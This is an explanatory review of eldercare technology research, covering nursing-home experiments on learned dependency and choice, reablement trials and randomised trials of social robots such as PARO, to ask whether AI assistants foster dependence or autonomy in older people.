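# Evidence from eldercare technology on whether AI assistants foster dependence or autonomy

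## What dependence and autonomy mean in eldercare

Eldercare technology is the equipment that older people, their families and care staff use to make up for failing strength or memory, raise the alarm after an accident, or provide company. It ranges from walking sticks to talking robots. Manufacturers and health services mostly promote it as a way to keep people independent. Critics have long worried that people who rely on a device will lose the skill it replaces, see less of other people, or have less say in their daily lives.

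Researchers have studied these hopes and worries for decades, and their findings bear on the newer question of whether AI assistants (software that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks for its user) leave people more or less able to run their own lives. Much of the disagreement comes from unclear terms. People often use "autonomy" and "independence" as synonyms, and "dependence" can mean anything from wearing glasses to being unable to cope when a robot breaks down.

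### The devices and the people who use them

Mobility aids are the oldest and probably the most familiar eldercare devices. In a 2011 national survey cited in *Incidence and dynamics of mobility device use among community-dwelling older adults* (Liu, Baumann and colleagues, 2024), 24.1% of older Americans had used one in the past month. Canes were the most common (16.4%), followed by walkers (11.6%), wheelchairs (6.1%) and scooters (2.3%).

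Telecare means alarms and sensors in the home, such as a pendant with a button or a fall detector, that alert a carer or a response service. Reminders and prompts range from a pillbox that beeps to a screen that takes someone through the steps of washing their hands. Social robots interact with people through touch, movement or speech; a well-known one is a furry seal that moves when stroked. Conversational assistants, which include smart speakers and chatbots, answer speech or typed text in ordinary language. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on these assistants and found that older people mostly did not accept them for health purposes, for reasons that included harm to independence, unreliable effects and loss of privacy. They wanted full control over the assistant.

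Users of eldercare technology range from healthy people living alone to care-home residents with dementia. People with mild cognitive impairment fall in between, with a measurable loss of memory or thinking that leaves most daily activities intact. WHO's *Healthy ageing and functional ability* (2020) notes that some 80-year-olds compare well with 30-year-olds physically and mentally, while others need help to dress and eat. Professionals usually describe a person's needs by activities of daily living, meaning basic self-care such as washing, dressing and eating, and by harder "instrumental" activities, such as shopping, handling money and managing medicines.

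*Behavioral adaptation and late-life disability*, an analysis of survey answers from 8,077 Americans aged 65 and over, ranks people in five stages by how they manage seven mobility and self-care activities. Only 31% were in the top stage, fully able. People who manage well with a device, such as a cane, rank just below them, followed by those who have cut back on an activity, those who struggle despite their adjustments, and those who receive help from someone.

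### Autonomy and independence

A woman whose fingers can no longer manage buttons depends on a nurse to dress her each morning. But she chooses her clothes and decides to get up at nine, and the nurse follows her choices. A man down the corridor can dress himself, but he has to do it at seven, in clothes the staff chose, so he is more independent than she is but has less autonomy.

Independence is doing a task without another person's help. Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life, including through help they have chosen. Liu, Daum and colleagues (2022), in *Ageing, technology, and health*, argue that health services conflate the two and generally prioritize independence, partly because the standard assessments measure what people can do by themselves. Some assessments count a mobility aid as help, which makes anyone who uses a walking stick dependent, although people usually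 buy one so they can walk without another person's help.

Researchers on long-term care also use Bart Collopy's 1988 distinction between decisional autonomy, which is being able to decide what happens, and executional autonomy, which is being able to carry it out oneself. The woman with the blouse has decisional but not executional autonomy. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that residents' sense of autonomy rests mainly on daily activities like dressing and much less on rare, big decisions.

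Van Loon, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, observed such choices in practice. One researcher followed 17 residents of two Dutch care units for about three hours each, through morning care, meals and activities. Some residents decided and acted for themselves, such as a woman who put on her lipstick with one hand and chose among three perfumes. Others gave instructions and let the nurse do the work. Some also let someone else choose. One woman was content to have her daughter, who visited daily, pick out her clothes because the daughter knew her taste.

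The same study describes a case where autonomy failed. A nurse woke a resident for her Friday shower. The resident said she felt unwell and did not want a shower, and she asked to stay in bed. When the nurse tried to put a slipper on her foot, she kicked it away, but the nurse put it on anyway. The resident's physical abilities were the same before and after, so a scale of daily activities would have shown no change. The study covered only seventeen people in two units, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a person can be denied a choice without losing physical ability.

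People with dementia still make decisions, though they find them harder to express. Boumans, van Boekel and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring how residential care facilities can enhance the autonomy of people*, observed two Dutch dementia homes that both consulted residents, to the point of ordering chips for a woman who did not want boiled potatoes. The homes differed in how much residents did for themselves. One ran on hospitality principles, and its staff added milk and sugar to the coffee before serving it. The other put the milk and sugar within reach, and residents added their own.

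Choice also comes first in law. In *General comment No. 5 (2017) on living independently*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defines independent living as freedom to choose and control one's life, and warns against reading it only as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. The committee's model of good help is a personal assistant whom the disabled person recruits, trains and directs, so someone who needs help with nearly everything can still be in charge of that help.

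### Four kinds of autonomy with an AI agent

Deciding and doing are enough to describe a morning wash. Software that acts on someone's behalf raises further questions, such as who can change its settings and whom it informs. Jiaxin An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, adapts a framework by Miso Kim into four parts:

- Decision-making autonomy is making informed choices when using the agent. In one study that An cites, low-income older people would accept advice on medicines or on whether to see a doctor, provided the agent made clear that the advice came from validated sources.
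- Goal-oriented autonomy is being able to use the agent for one's own ends, for instance to gather financial information for retirement.
- Control autonomy is being able to configure the agent: to turn off exercise reminders, to limit what it records, or to decide what it passes on to others.
- Social responsibility autonomy is fitting the agent responsibly into life with other people, as in a shared nursing-home lounge, or when talking to a machine competes with seeing friends. An found no existing study that explicitly addressed it.

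An also describes how much of a task an agent might take over. In a search for health information, a passive agent waits for a question and looks where the user tells it to, while a more active one guesses what the user needs, picks the sources and summarises the results. The more active agent saves effort, but An notes that it also raises the concern about over-reliance. The four-part account doesn't cover loss of skill. Someone could make informed choices, reach their goals, control every setting and use the agent considerately, yet forget how to look anything up without it. The proposed questionnaires would measure how autonomous people feel, so detecting this loss would take a separate test.

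### When dependence is a harm

Functional dependence is a neutral term for needing a person or device to complete a task. Liu and colleagues give the example of Henry Evans, a man with quadriplegia who uses a robot called Stretch to help him shave, play fetch with the dog and give his wife a flower. He depends on the robot completely for these tasks. Without it, he would have to rely on another person or give up the tasks, and neither would give him more autonomy.

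Su and Mejía (2022), in *Using Assistive Technologies as a Measure to Support Well-Being in Late-Life Disabilities*, followed older Americans through five survey rounds and found that well-being was lower at each successive step of a scale combining disability with device use. This is weak evidence against devices, since people further along the scale are also more disabled, but it does suggest that a device seldom fully makes up for the loss of ability that made it necessary.

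Dependence can also cause harm that having a choice does not remove. Van der Weele, Bredewold and colleagues (2020), in *What is the problem of dependency?*, found that professionals in group homes for people with intellectual disabilities dealt with dependency as a problem of parity (being on an equal footing with others) and self-worth, as well as self-determination. The person who chooses a device is also not always the person who lives with it. *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns*, an article on smart homes for frail older people, cites research in which caregivers saw more benefit in the technology than older people did, and some older people felt they could do without it.

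Emotional dependence means relying on a robot or chatbot for comfort so much that its absence causes distress or that it displaces other people. Refusing to come to dinner because the robot is away for repair probably meets this definition, but simply being fond of the robot does not. Critics of social robots also object to deception, which means causing or exploiting a false belief about what a device is, feels or does, or about who is behind it. A resident who believes that the robot seal misses her at night may be deceived without being emotionally dependent, and people can also become dependent without being deceived.

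Skill loss is a decline in what a person can do without the device, beyond the decline that would have happened anyway. The usual explanation is disuse. A man who gets the right tablets from a dispenser every day no longer practises telling them apart, and after a year he may not be able to. Human help may create dependence in the same way. Two approaches are meant to prevent this. Reablement is care that helps a person regain or keep the ability to do tasks, instead of doing the tasks for them. Graded prompting means starting with the least help that might work and giving more only if the person remains stuck.

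### How to measure skill loss

Measuring whether a device fosters dependence or autonomy requires scores for both aided performance, which is what a person can do with the device, and unaided performance, which is what the same person can do without it. The WHO's classification of disability, the ICF, makes a similar distinction. The University of Sydney's *ICF at a glance* (2023) defines "capacity" as what someone can do in a standardised setting, often a clinic, and "performance" as what they actually do in their usual setting. This is not quite the same distinction, because the surroundings can differ as well as the aids. If a researcher tested people with the device at home and without it in a clinic, they could not tell whether the device or the setting had affected the scores.

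From these scores come two quantities:

Support effect = users' aided performance − users' unaided performance, at the same time

Skill-loss effect = change in users' unaided performance − change in controls' unaided performance

Controls are comparable people who did not get the device. Suppose a researcher tests both groups on 20 household tasks, with these invented results:

| Average tasks managed | At the start, unaided | A year later, unaided | A year later, with the device |
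|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| Controls | 12 | 10 | no device |

The support effect is 17 − 9 = 8 tasks. Users' unaided score fell by 3 and the controls' by 2, so the skill-loss effect is (−3) − (−2) = −1. A negative number means that users lost more skill than the controls, while a positive one would mean that the device helped to preserve skill, as a walking frame might by keeping someone walking.

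While the device is working, the two effects add up to 8 − 1 = 7 tasks, which is the gap between the users' 17 and the controls' 10. A study that tests people only with the device would find this total but could not separate the two effects. If the users' unaided score had dropped to 5, the support effect would be 12 and the skill-loss effect −5, and the total would still be 7. But users would then manage 4 fewer tasks whenever the device failed. Few trials have collected all the figures needed, and most robot trials measured mood.

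Leaving out the controls leads to the opposite mistake. The users lost three tasks, and without a comparison the device seems to have caused all three losses, although two would have happened anyway. Decline is steep in old age: Liu, Baumann and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which 74% of people who used no mobility aid at 85 had started using one by 90. Some people also improve. In the paper's own American data, just over half of new spells of mobility-aid use ended within a year, presumably in some cases because the person had recovered. A control group is needed to separate these changes from the device's effect.

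The unaided test can be hard to run safely and hard to interpret. Taking a walking frame from an unsteady person is dangerous, so some skills can be tested only in part or with someone standing by. A person who does badly on the first day without a reminder may be out of practice and recover within a week, which is a milder loss than a lasting one.

### Reading the trials

Comparing people who use a device with people who don't shows the device's effect only if the two groups are otherwise similar, and in ordinary life they aren't. In the 2011 American survey, 45.2% of people with mobility aids also had someone's help getting about, compared with 24.8% of people without aids. Frailer people are more likely to have both an aid and a helper, so the gap doesn't show that aids make people need more help.

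Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the device or programme, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. Andresen and Puggaard (2008), in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, describe a randomised trial in nine Danish nursing homes. They drew lots to assign residents either to 12 weeks of activities based on each resident's wishes or to usual care. Assistants who did not know the group assignments measured residents' sense of autonomy at the start, after 12 weeks and after 24. The planned analysis compared the change in one group with the change in the other, the same subtraction as in the skill-loss formula. However, the trial measured how much self-determination residents felt they had, so even a clear result would not show what they could do unaided.

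Chance can still affect the result of a small trial. Andresen and Puggaard aimed for at least 60 people in each group and ended up with 28 and 22. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the measured effect is by giving a range around it. If a trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true effect. If the skill-loss effect of −1 had an interval from −3 to +1, the data would be consistent with a loss of three tasks, no effect, or a small gain. A finding of "no significant effect" would therefore not show that the device was harmless. More participants generally make the interval narrower.

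Trials also use different scales, but a standardised effect size makes their results roughly comparable. It is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread. If scores on the 20 tasks had a standard deviation of 4, a loss of one task would be an effect of −0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't reflect which task was lost, and it may be the one that lets a person live alone.

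Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, which combines length and quality of life in one number. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health counts as less, depending on how people value that state. An alarm that raised someone's quality of life from 0.60 to 0.65 for two years would yield 0.1 of a quality-adjusted life year, and a health service can compare that gain with the alarm's price. Because the number is based on quality of life with the alarm, it can rise even as the person's unaided abilities fall.

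## Experiments on help and choice in nursing homes

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists studying American nursing homes suspected that the homes caused some of their residents' frailty, because staff did tasks and made decisions that residents could have handled themselves. They tested this idea in experiments that used jigsaw puzzles, house plants and visits from students. Most of the studies were small and some have serious faults, but they describe the mechanism people usually have in mind when they say that a machine makes its user dependent.

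### Help with a puzzle

Avorn and Langer (1982), in *Induced disability in nursing home patients*, came closest to testing skill loss directly. They gave 72 residents a simple jigsaw puzzle, recorded how much each completed and how fast, and then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had practice sessions in which someone helped them place the pieces, another had sessions in which someone only encouraged them, and the third had no sessions. When all the residents tried a puzzle again without help, the helped group did worse than at the start and the encouraged group did better.

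Skill loss can be calculated from these scores, but the gap between the helped and the encouraged residents overstates the harm of help, because the encouraged residents also had practice and praise. The helped residents' drop below their own first score is better evidence of harm, since people usually do a puzzle better the second time.

Disuse is a poor explanation for the result, because a few short sessions are too brief for muscles to weaken or for anyone to forget how to do a jigsaw. Langer thought that a woman who gets help with an easy puzzle may conclude that other people think she can't do it, and then try less hard. If so, she has lost confidence, which she might regain quickly, and the same help offered differently might do no harm. The experiment can't show how long the effect lasts, or whether it extends to tasks that matter more to people than a jigsaw.

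### What staff responded to

The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues looked for the same process in ordinary care. They watched residents wash and dress in the morning and wrote down each thing a resident did and what the staff did next. *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980) covers 48 patients and six staff over 11 mornings. *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980) covers 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days, with 1,428 recorded actions, 865 of them by staff.

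When a resident acted dependently, for instance by waiting for someone to wash her, staff most often supported the dependence, and she may have needed the help. But staff also supported dependence more often than independence after a resident had done something for herself. A replication, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence* (1983), covered 40 residents for 14 days at a time on three occasions, three months apart. Dependent self-care reliably brought a supportive response, so needing help with washing was the surest way for a resident to get company. Independent self-care, sitting idle and being obstructive brought no consistent response, and constructive activity, such as joining in with something, brought support only some of the time.

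Baltes called the result learned dependency. The theory behind it is reinforcement, the tendency of people to repeat what brings a reward and to drop what brings nothing. Applied to a resident with stiff fingers, it runs like this:

1. She starts buttoning her cardigan. It is slow work, and the assistant, who has other people to dress, either pays no attention or takes over.
2. On another morning she waits. The assistant comes, does the buttons and chats while doing them.
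3. Conversation is scarce in the home, so the attention acts as a reward, and she waits more often.
4. With less practice she gets slower. The assistant sees her waiting and concludes that she can't dress herself.
5. The assistant now begins before she has tried, and she has fewer chances to show that she could.

The process differs from learned helplessness, a better-known idea from the same period, in which people become passive because nothing they do makes a difference. The woman with the cardigan does less because she has learned that it gives her some control over when people come to her.

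The observations directly support the first two steps. The third is an inference from the pattern, and the fourth and fifth go beyond what was measured, because the observers recorded what residents did without testing what they were able to do. Some of the findings also fit the theory badly. Barton and colleagues found that independent actions were residents' most common behavior, although staff seldom supported them, and suggested that people keep washing and dressing themselves for reasons of their own. In the 1983 replication, long-stay residents behaved much like newer ones. If the loop kept eroding independence year after year, the long-stay residents should have been more dependent. Most of the change may happen in the first weeks, or the frailest residents may have died before anyone observed them, but the study gives no direct sign of a continuing decline.

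*The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a recent theoretical article, makes the stronger claim that staff can create needs in people who did not have them. Observing how staff and residents respond to each other cannot establish this, since staff may help certain residents because they are already declining. Only changing the staff's behaviour can separate cause from effect.

### Changing how staff help

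Baltes and two colleagues made that change in the early 1990s. *The process of successful ageing* (Baltes and Carstensen, 1996) describes how the team trained caregivers to notice when they were unintentionally fostering dependence, and to support independent behaviour instead. Residents then did more for themselves. This is better evidence for the third step of the loop than observation alone, though it again concerns what people did in daily life.

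*Improving Morning Care Routines of Nursing Home Residents with Dementia* reports on residents who went through three phases of care: their usual care, a phase in which the carer tried to draw out their remaining dressing skills, and practice to turn those skills into habits. Within five days of starting the second phase, residents spent more of the session dressing, with and without assistance, and carers spent less of it physically helping. Disruptive behaviour also fell. The gains held through the three weeks of habit training, and even people with very severe impairment responded.

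Residents with severe dementia are unlikely to have relearned lost skills in five days, so they probably still had the abilities but had no chance to use them under usual care. This affects how to interpret "dependence" in any study of help, whether from people or machines. Someone who has stopped doing a task may have lost the skill or may simply have no occasion to use it, and observers can't tell which until the help is reduced. However, a carer was still prompting the residents, so the gains show how they performed with skilled support but don't show what they would have managed alone.

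Some people have much less ability in reserve. Kelman, in *An Experiment in the Rehabilitation of Nursing Home Patients* (1962), studied disabled people on public assistance in commercial homes in New York and concluded that they had "an extremely limited potential for improvement in self-care". His study tested medical rehabilitation rather than a change in everyday staff behavior, but its result is still a reason not to assume that over-helping explains most of the disability in a home.

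Interviews with nursing assistants in Hunan, China, suggest that the causes of dependence are hard to separate. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, the assistants described residents who had received a lot of help for a long time and no longer believed they could do without it. The assistants also described residents' pain, dizziness, weak muscles and fear of falling. One woman used to insist on sitting in her wheelchair, but then she broke her leg and had to stay in bed. When staff later offered her the chair again, she no longer wanted it. Her dependence began with an injury and continued out of habit, so her case only partly fits the reinforcement loop.

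Asking staff whether they over-help is not very useful, because people are poor judges of their own habits. *Do nursing staff encourage functional activity among nursing home residents* surveyed 368 staff, and between 66% and 86% said they always or almost always encouraged self-care, depending on the activity. Baltes's observers had seen something quite different, though in other homes and decades earlier. The same staff were more candid about housework. Only 11% said they almost always encouraged residents to fold or put away clothes, and 45% said so about making sandwiches.

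### Dependence that serves a purpose

Baltes argued, with Laura Carstensen, that old people have limited strength and attention and do well to use them for what matters most. She did not conclude that carers should withhold help. The theory is called selective optimisation with compensation. Selection means dropping some goals to concentrate on others, compensation means finding another way to reach a goal when the old way fails, and optimisation means practising and working at what remains. An ageing marathon runner might enter fewer and easier races, warm up for longer, and train and eat more carefully for the races he keeps.

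Handing a task to someone else can be a form of compensation. Baltes and Carstensen imagine a resident who asks for an arm to lean on while walking to the music room. The request is sensible if she wants to play the piano, because she arrives with the energy to play, but it works against her if she wants to keep her legs strong. An observer counting dependent acts would score both cases the same.

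The example also shows a limit of the skill-loss measure. Suppose the pianist's unaided walking declines faster than it would have without the arm, but her playing does not decline. She has lost skill in one activity and protected another that she values more. Whether that was a good exchange depends on whether she chose it and knew her walking would suffer. A resident who is given an arm to lean on because the corridor is busy and the staff are in a hurry loses the same skill without having made that choice.

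Some evidence suggests that accepting help and feeling in charge go together. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, which pools earlier studies, found that residents who experienced more autonomy were also more willing to rely on staff, one of the stronger links in the data. Research cited in the review suggests that shame is a reason, since people who felt ashamed of their impairments asked for less help and felt less autonomous. This kind of link can run in both directions, though, because people who trust the staff may come to feel freer.

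### Responsibility and a plant

Langer and Rodin (1976) described the best-known experiment in the field in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*. They suspected that nursing home residents' debility came partly from having almost no decisions to make. Their study included 47 residents on the fourth floor and 44 on the second floor of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut.

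The home's administrator held a meeting on each floor. He told fourth-floor residents that it was up to them how to arrange their rooms and spend their time, and that they should speak up if they wanted something changed. They could pick a plant to look after and choose which of two evenings to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed how much the staff wanted to do for residents. Nurses handed out plants to these residents and watered them, and staff assigned the film night.

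Three weeks later, nurses who did not know the purpose of the study rated 93% of the fourth-floor residents as improved overall, compared with 21% on the second floor. Fourth-floor residents also reported being happier and more active. After 18 months, nurses still rated the fourth-floor group more favourably, and 7 of its 47 members (15%) had died, compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor.

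The study became famous for its finding on deaths, which is its weakest result. Rodin and Langer first reported the difference as clearly significant, then published a correction that put it short of the usual threshold. A simple calculation from the counts gives a difference of 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32 points fewer deaths to 2 points more, which is compatible with either a large benefit or none.

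Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 91 residents as if chance had assigned each of them separately. The researchers had picked a floor at random for each message, so chance made only one decision. People on a floor share nurses, routines and neighbours, and if the fourth floor had a better head nurse that winter, her influence would be impossible to tell apart from the administrator's talk. Statisticians usually allow for shared surroundings by dividing the sample size by a "design effect":

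Design effect = 1 + (people per group − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores between groups. If it were a modest 0.05, the design effect for two floors averaging 45.5 people would be about 3.2, and the 91 residents would provide about as much information as 28 independent observations. The correction can't really be made in this study, because estimating how much floors differ for other reasons requires more than one floor per message.

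Missing data also weaken the evidence. The World Database of Happiness lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51% in its entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. The study also had no comparison floor where residents heard neither talk. The nurses judged that 71% of second-floor residents had got worse within three weeks, so the talk about how well the staff would look after everyone may have done harm, and the talk about responsibility may have done less good than it seems.

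Banziger and Roush addressed that last problem a few years later by adding a control group. The database's entry for their study, *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, describes 40 residents of an Ohio home. Some heard a message about making their own decisions and took charge of a bird feeder at their window, others heard that the staff were responsible for their happiness, and the rest formed the control group. Banziger and Roush reported benefits for the residents with feeders, but the estimates are rough because the three groups had only 40 people between them. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* repeated the two messages with 14 residents in each group and measured self-esteem and how competent people felt. In south-west England, residents of one floor of a new care home helped choose the décor and later reported better wellbeing than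 residents of another floor who had no say, but this study has the same problem as the earlier comparison of two floors.

The results are mostly in the same direction, and having choices probably does affect how people feel. But the evidence comes from many small studies and no large one, and small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. The researchers measured mood, alertness, activity and survival, but not whether residents who had more say could do more without help.

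### Visits that stopped

Langer and Rodin had combined a speech, a plant, a film and some extra attention, so nobody could tell which part had worked. Schulz (1976), in *Effects of control and predictability on the physical and psychological well-being of the institutionalized aged*, separated the effects of control from those of predictability. People who control an event can usually also predict it, and they might benefit from the predictability rather than the control.

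Schulz assigned 40 residents of a retirement home individually to four groups. Students visited three of the groups for about two months, and the fourth had no visits. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and for how long. Those in the second had no say but knew the schedule in advance, and in the third the student came unannounced. Schulz matched the visits so that all three groups had about the same amount of company.

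Residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health, mood and activity than those who had surprise visits or none. But residents who could predict the visits but not control them did just as well. Knowing when someone will come may be most of what matters to a lonely person, because it gives them something to look forward to. With about ten people in each group, Schulz could easily have missed a real difference between control and prediction, so the result doesn't show that choice is irrelevant, but it is a reason not to credit every benefit in these experiments to autonomy.

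In *Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions*, Schulz and Hanusa (1978) collected ratings of the residents' health and zest for life 24, 30 and 42 months after the students' visits ended. The two groups that had gained from the visits declined steeply, while the other two stayed fairly stable. If the researchers had stopped measuring when the programme ended, they would have recorded only its benefits.

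Part of the fall may be a statistical artefact. Groups that score highest in a small trial do so partly by luck, so their later scores tend to drift back towards the average. Schulz and Hanusa offered a psychological explanation that also accounts for the more durable results in Connecticut. Langer and Rodin's residents had heard that they could run their own lives, and they could go on believing it after the researchers left. Schulz's residents owed their improvement to a student, and nothing sustained it after the student left.

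This account is plausible, but it rests on comparing two small experiments in different homes. Even if it is wrong, giving someone a dependable pleasure and then removing it may leave them worse off than never having given it. The same risk arises when a pilot project ends and a companion robot goes back to its maker.

### Trials of reablement

Reablement applies the idea of helping less to care in people's own homes. In ordinary home care, a worker might come each day and make lunch. A reablement worker comes for a limited period, often six to twelve weeks, and agrees on a goal with the person, such as making their own lunch again. The worker practises the task with them, perhaps moves the pans to a lower shelf, and does less as they manage more. Human workers provided the reablement in the trials described here, though developers have since tried giving part of the role to a voice assistant.

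Cochrane, Furlong and colleagues (2016), in *Time-limited home-care reablement services for maintaining and improving the functional independence of older adults*, found two randomised trials comparing reablement with usual home care. Lewin and colleagues studied 750 people in Western Australia, and Tuntland and colleagues studied 61 in Norway. After nine to twelve months, people who had received reablement functioned slightly better than those who had received usual care (standardised effect 0.30, confidence interval 0.06 to 0.53). Reablement made little or no difference to deaths.

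The reviewers rated the evidence on function as very low in quality, so the true effect could be substantially different. Only 249 of the 811 participants contributed to that result. Participants and care workers inevitably knew which service they were part of, and in the Australian trial some people did not receive the service they were randomly assigned. The proportion of Australian participants approved for a higher level of personal care within two years was also about 13% lower in the programme group. That might reflect better functioning, but assessors could also have been slower to recommend more care for people who had just been through a programme designed to reduce it.

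In the Norwegian trial, the benefit appeared only in participants' ratings of their own performance. They named the activities that mattered to them and scored how well they did them on a ten-point scale. After three months, the reablement group's scores were about 1.5 points higher. There was no clear difference in tests of physical function or ratings of quality of life. Participants may have improved at the specific tasks they had practised, which general tests would not detect, or they may have felt more capable without being so.

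Rooijackers and colleagues (2021) tested a version in which Dutch home-care teams learned to encourage clients to be active during normal visits. In the trial of 264 older people, clients of the trained teams spent no less time sitting than clients of teams without the training, and their daily functioning was no better. Training staff evidently does not guarantee that people do more. The result was disappointing compared with the one Baltes had reported from nursing homes.

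Even a positive result from one of these trials would not prove that ordinary home care causes disability. Both groups receive help, so a difference between them might arise because one group benefits from practice or because the other declines from losing it. Distinguishing these explanations would require a third group that receives no care, and withholding care from people who need it would be unethical.

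The largest test inside institutions, by Willingale, Brown, Arroll and colleagues in New Zealand, randomised 41 whole care homes with 682 residents, which avoids the weakness of comparing two floors. With the same assumed correlation of 0.05 within homes, it would provide about as much information as a trial that randomised 380 people individually. In half the homes, a nurse helped each resident set a goal and built activities towards it into the daily routine, which the usual care assistants then continued. Residents in the other homes received social visits, so that extra attention alone could not explain a difference.

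After a year, the programme had made no difference overall to function, quality of life or falls. Residents with normal cognition may have kept slightly more of their physical function. Those with impaired cognition gained nothing measurable, and they were more likely to be depressed than similar residents who had visitors instead.

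## Randomised trials of social robots

Care homes can't always find social visitors like those in the New Zealand trial, and supporters of social robots see them as company when nobody is free. Researchers have tested this idea in dozens of randomised trials, but they mostly measured whether a robot made people calmer or happier, so the results are much better evidence about mood than about dependence.

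### The pooled results

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) covers 34 randomised studies of robots that interact socially with people, with 2,476 participants in 17 countries. The robots include PARO (a furry robot seal), humanoids such as Nao and Pepper, and robot pets. Only 14 of the studies involved older people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, while nine involved autistic children and four involved children in hospital. Only two of the 34 took place in people's homes or the community.

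Kim and Jeon chose seven outcomes in advance and calculated an average effect for each, using data from 20 of the studies. They measured effects with Hedges' g, a standardised effect size corrected for small samples. Positive values favour the robots.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 |
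| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 504 | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 |
| Social and communication skills | 5 | 151 | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.42) | −1.66 to 2.56 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 |

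The only statistically significant result is for neuropsychiatric symptoms, the emotional and behavioural symptoms of dementia, such as anxiety, apathy, agitation and delusions. Some of the other rows have little to do with old age. All five trials of social skills involved autistic children, and the stress and pain row combines children undergoing medical procedures with older people in long-term distress. None of the seven outcomes is dependence, autonomy, contact with other people or the ability to manage daily tasks.

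Even the significant result lost significance in five cases out of six when Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time and recalculated. One of the six trials, by Petersen and colleagues, is hard to interpret. Its table shows anxiety and depression scores rising more among PARO users than among controls, which would normally mean that the PARO users got worse, but its conclusion describes less stress and anxiety. Kim and Jeon treated the numbers as improvements. Without that trial, the average falls only from 0.44 to 0.40, but the confidence interval widens to include zero. The problem is therefore more that six trials are too few to estimate the average precisely than that the average depends on one striking result.

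Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 studies as having a low risk of bias, mainly because residents and staff inevitably know who has a robot. When they excluded the four studies at high risk of bias, the averages barely changed. But only one of the four studies they cite for this test is among the four they had earlier named as high-risk. This may be a numbering error, but it makes the test hard to rely on.

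### What the prediction interval means for a care home

The manager of a care home who is thinking of buying a robot needs to know what it would do there, and the average across other places only partly answers that. The confidence interval describes only that average. A prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall, and it is wider because settings differ:

Prediction interval = average effect ± t × √(between-study variance + standard error²)

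The between-study variance measures how much true effects differ from one study to another, and t is a multiplier that allows for the small number of studies. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the variance is 0.088, the standard error is about 0.16 and t is 2.57. The square root of the variance plus the squared standard error is about 0.34, and multiplying it by t gives 0.86. The interval is therefore 0.44 ± 0.86, or −0.42 to 1.30, which would range from noticeably worse symptoms in some homes to a very large improvement in others.

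On the same assumptions, roughly seven homes in eight would see some benefit and one in eight some harm, so benefit can be much more likely than harm even when the interval includes zero. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the average of 0.44 is accurate.

More trials would shrink the standard error, but they wouldn't make care homes more alike. If the variance stayed at 0.088, even an unlimited number of trials would leave a prediction interval of about −0.14 to 1.02. It would be more useful to find out which residents and which ways of using the robot produce the good results. Until somebody does, a manager would do better to borrow a robot for a couple of months than to buy one based on the average.

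### PARO and the same toy switched off

The largest trial of PARO, a robot seal, can separate the effects of its movements and sounds from those of having something soft to hold. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, randomised 28 Australian care homes with 415 residents who had dementia. In nine homes, each resident in the study had PARO for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten homes, residents had the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and the other nine homes continued with usual care. An assistant followed a short script when handing over the seal, then left the resident alone with it until it was time to collect it, so a skilled session leader couldn't have produced the effects.

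The researchers filmed residents and coded their behaviour. Over the ten weeks, residents looked at the working robot a good deal more than at the disabled one (effect size 0.61) and talked somewhat more (0.29). Residents' pleasure, sadness, anger, anxiety and agitation did not clearly differ between the two.

Compared with usual care, both seals produced slightly better results. The robot increased visible pleasure (0.20) and reduced agitation seen on video (0.12), both small effects by the usual convention. Care staff's ratings of agitation on a standard form showed no difference between the three groups, but many staff never completed the form, and only about half of the residents have usable scores.

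Novelty seems to explain part of the benefit, because the robot's advantage in pleasure shrank over the weeks. Compared with usual care, the advantage was 0.78 in the first week, 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Compared with the toy, it was 0.59 in the first week, with no clear difference after that. If Moyle and colleagues had stopped after a week, they would have concluded that the robot gave residents much more pleasure than the toy. Nine of the 34 studies in Kim and Jeon's review consisted of a single session.

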